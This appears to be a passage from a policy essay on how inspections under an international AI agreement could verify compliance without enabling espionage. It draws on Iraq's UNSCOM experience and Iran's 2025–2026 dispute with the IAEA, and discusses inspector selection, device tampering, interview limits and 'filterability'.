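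The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. They also wanted to question staff of the Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programs and also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

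American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an innocent state would be to obstruct inspectors too. Suppose state A thinks there is a 5% chance that state B is cheating, and B refuses an inspection. If 90% of guilty states and 10% of innocent ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 9, and A's estimate should rise to about 32%. If fear of spies would lead 60% of innocent states to refuse, instead of 10%, the ratio is only 1.5, and the estimate should rise to about 7%.

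Coe and Vaynman think that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This may be too confident, because Iraq let inspectors into presidential palaces after they returned in 2002 and the United States invaded anyway.

### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Iran has to worry about being bombed as well as spied on. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution against Iran, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

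In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left. They have since regained access to the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes didn't damage. It was the only place they inspected in the most recent quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran hasn't said what happened to the enriched uranium.

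The attack also prevented inspectors from making a planned visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, the day after Iran declared it. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the agency's inability to check Iran's uranium isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it to weapons.

A second war began on February 28, 2026, and included more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had last done so 20 years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026).

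Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of helping the attackers. Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organization, said in a November 2026 interview that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was an "obedient agent" who passed sensitive information to Iran's enemies. Al-Ahed News' sympathetic account of the interview, *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries*, doesn't mention any particular document that Grossi supposedly passed on. A foreign ministry spokesman has also accused Grossi of turning the agency's technical reports into a justification for war.

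Even if nobody leaks anything, inspections could help Iran's enemies. The IAEA sends its reports to member states, including the United States and Israel. If inspectors reported that a tunnel still held enriched uranium, both countries would know where to strike. This is a problem for Vaynman and Volpe's argument that nuclear inspections are fairly safe because they reveal little about the rest of the military. Iran's enemies want to destroy the nuclear sites themselves. A state that thought a rival might bomb or sabotage its data centers would have the same reason to fear inspections.

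But keeping inspectors out hasn't made Iran safe either. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that inspectors haven't been able to enter, after saying the United States had seen activity there.

In November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors couldn't visit the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small steps. An AI agreement could settle in advance what happens to inspections during a conflict, for instance by barring any state that has attacked a site from seeing reports about the equipment that survived.

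### Choosing inspectors both sides can accept

States can usually reject inspectors by name before a visit. B could therefore keep out known intelligence officers and people who recently worked for a rival AI company. But it would be less likely to spot an inspector whom A's intelligence service recruited after B approved her.

B could also use its right of refusal to weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, who Grossi said made up about a third of the core group working in Iran. In 2019 it had turned an inspector away from Natanz, claiming that a detector had found traces of explosives on her. The IAEA disputed Iran's account. An AI agreement could limit how many people a state may reject and require a replacement with the same skills.

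Teams of several nationalities make it harder for one government to control an inspection. UNSCOM employed people from many countries, but American technicians still hid antennas in its equipment. An AI inspection team would need at least two people of different nationalities who understood each device well enough to notice tampering. This could be hard to arrange if most of the specialists came from the United States and China.

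### Controlling devices and questions

Suppose A brings ten identical power meters, and B picks one at random to install and another to take apart. If A has hidden a transmitter in only one of them, B has a 10% chance of installing that meter and a 10% chance of taking it apart. If all ten contain transmitters, B will take one of them apart, although its engineers still have to recognize the transmitter. Both sides should then watch the meter being installed, since B might alter it to give false readings.

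A list of agreed questions can keep interviewers away from training methods, but it also makes the answers easier to rehearse. Answers to seemingly harmless questions can still give away secrets. If A asks 50 of B's engineers what broke last month and how long the repairs took, it can estimate how reliable B's data centers are. A and B could agree on topics instead of exact wording, and limit how often A may ask about each one.

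### Former inspectors and military sites

A's inspectors will still know B's secrets after they leave the job. An agreement can forbid them to reveal what they learned, but B can't easily enforce this against a former inspector living in A. If an inspectorate of 200 people limited everyone's service to seven years, as the OPCW normally does, about 29 would leave each year. Many would probably look for work at AI companies. One might use an idea from B's data center without remembering where she learned it.

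If inspectors had to wait before joining an AI company, the secrets they had learned would be less valuable by then, because training methods go out of date. But specialists would be less willing to become inspectors if they couldn't return to their careers afterward. The inspectorate might have to pay them during the waiting period.

B can also reduce what there is to steal by keeping AI chips away from military bases and secret work. If a hall serves only ordinary customers, B has less reason to fear visitors. But separate buildings can be expensive, and governments may want to use the same chips for commercial and military work. The agreement would still have to cover military sites, or B could cheat there.

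### Letting B check what A kept

B would be safer if it could see what A had learned. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving full access to a third party that reveals only whether B is complying. But B might not trust the third party to keep its secrets, especially after the US used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq.

The article in War on the Rocks proposes *filterability*, meaning that the inspected side should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, A and B could put a data center's activity records into a computer that both had examined. The computer would report only whether the records matched B's declaration, and both sides would then watch the copies being destroyed. According to the article, nobody knows whether this could withstand a determined state. Destroying the copies would also leave A with less evidence to re-examine if it later suspected that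 the records were false.

This works better for devices than for people, because B can inspect a computer's output but can't check what an inspector remembers. A also can't show B its interview notes without exposing the engineers who spoke. A could instead give B a list of the topics covered in, say, 100 interviews, without names or answers. B would then know whether A had asked about training methods, but not how much the engineers had told A.
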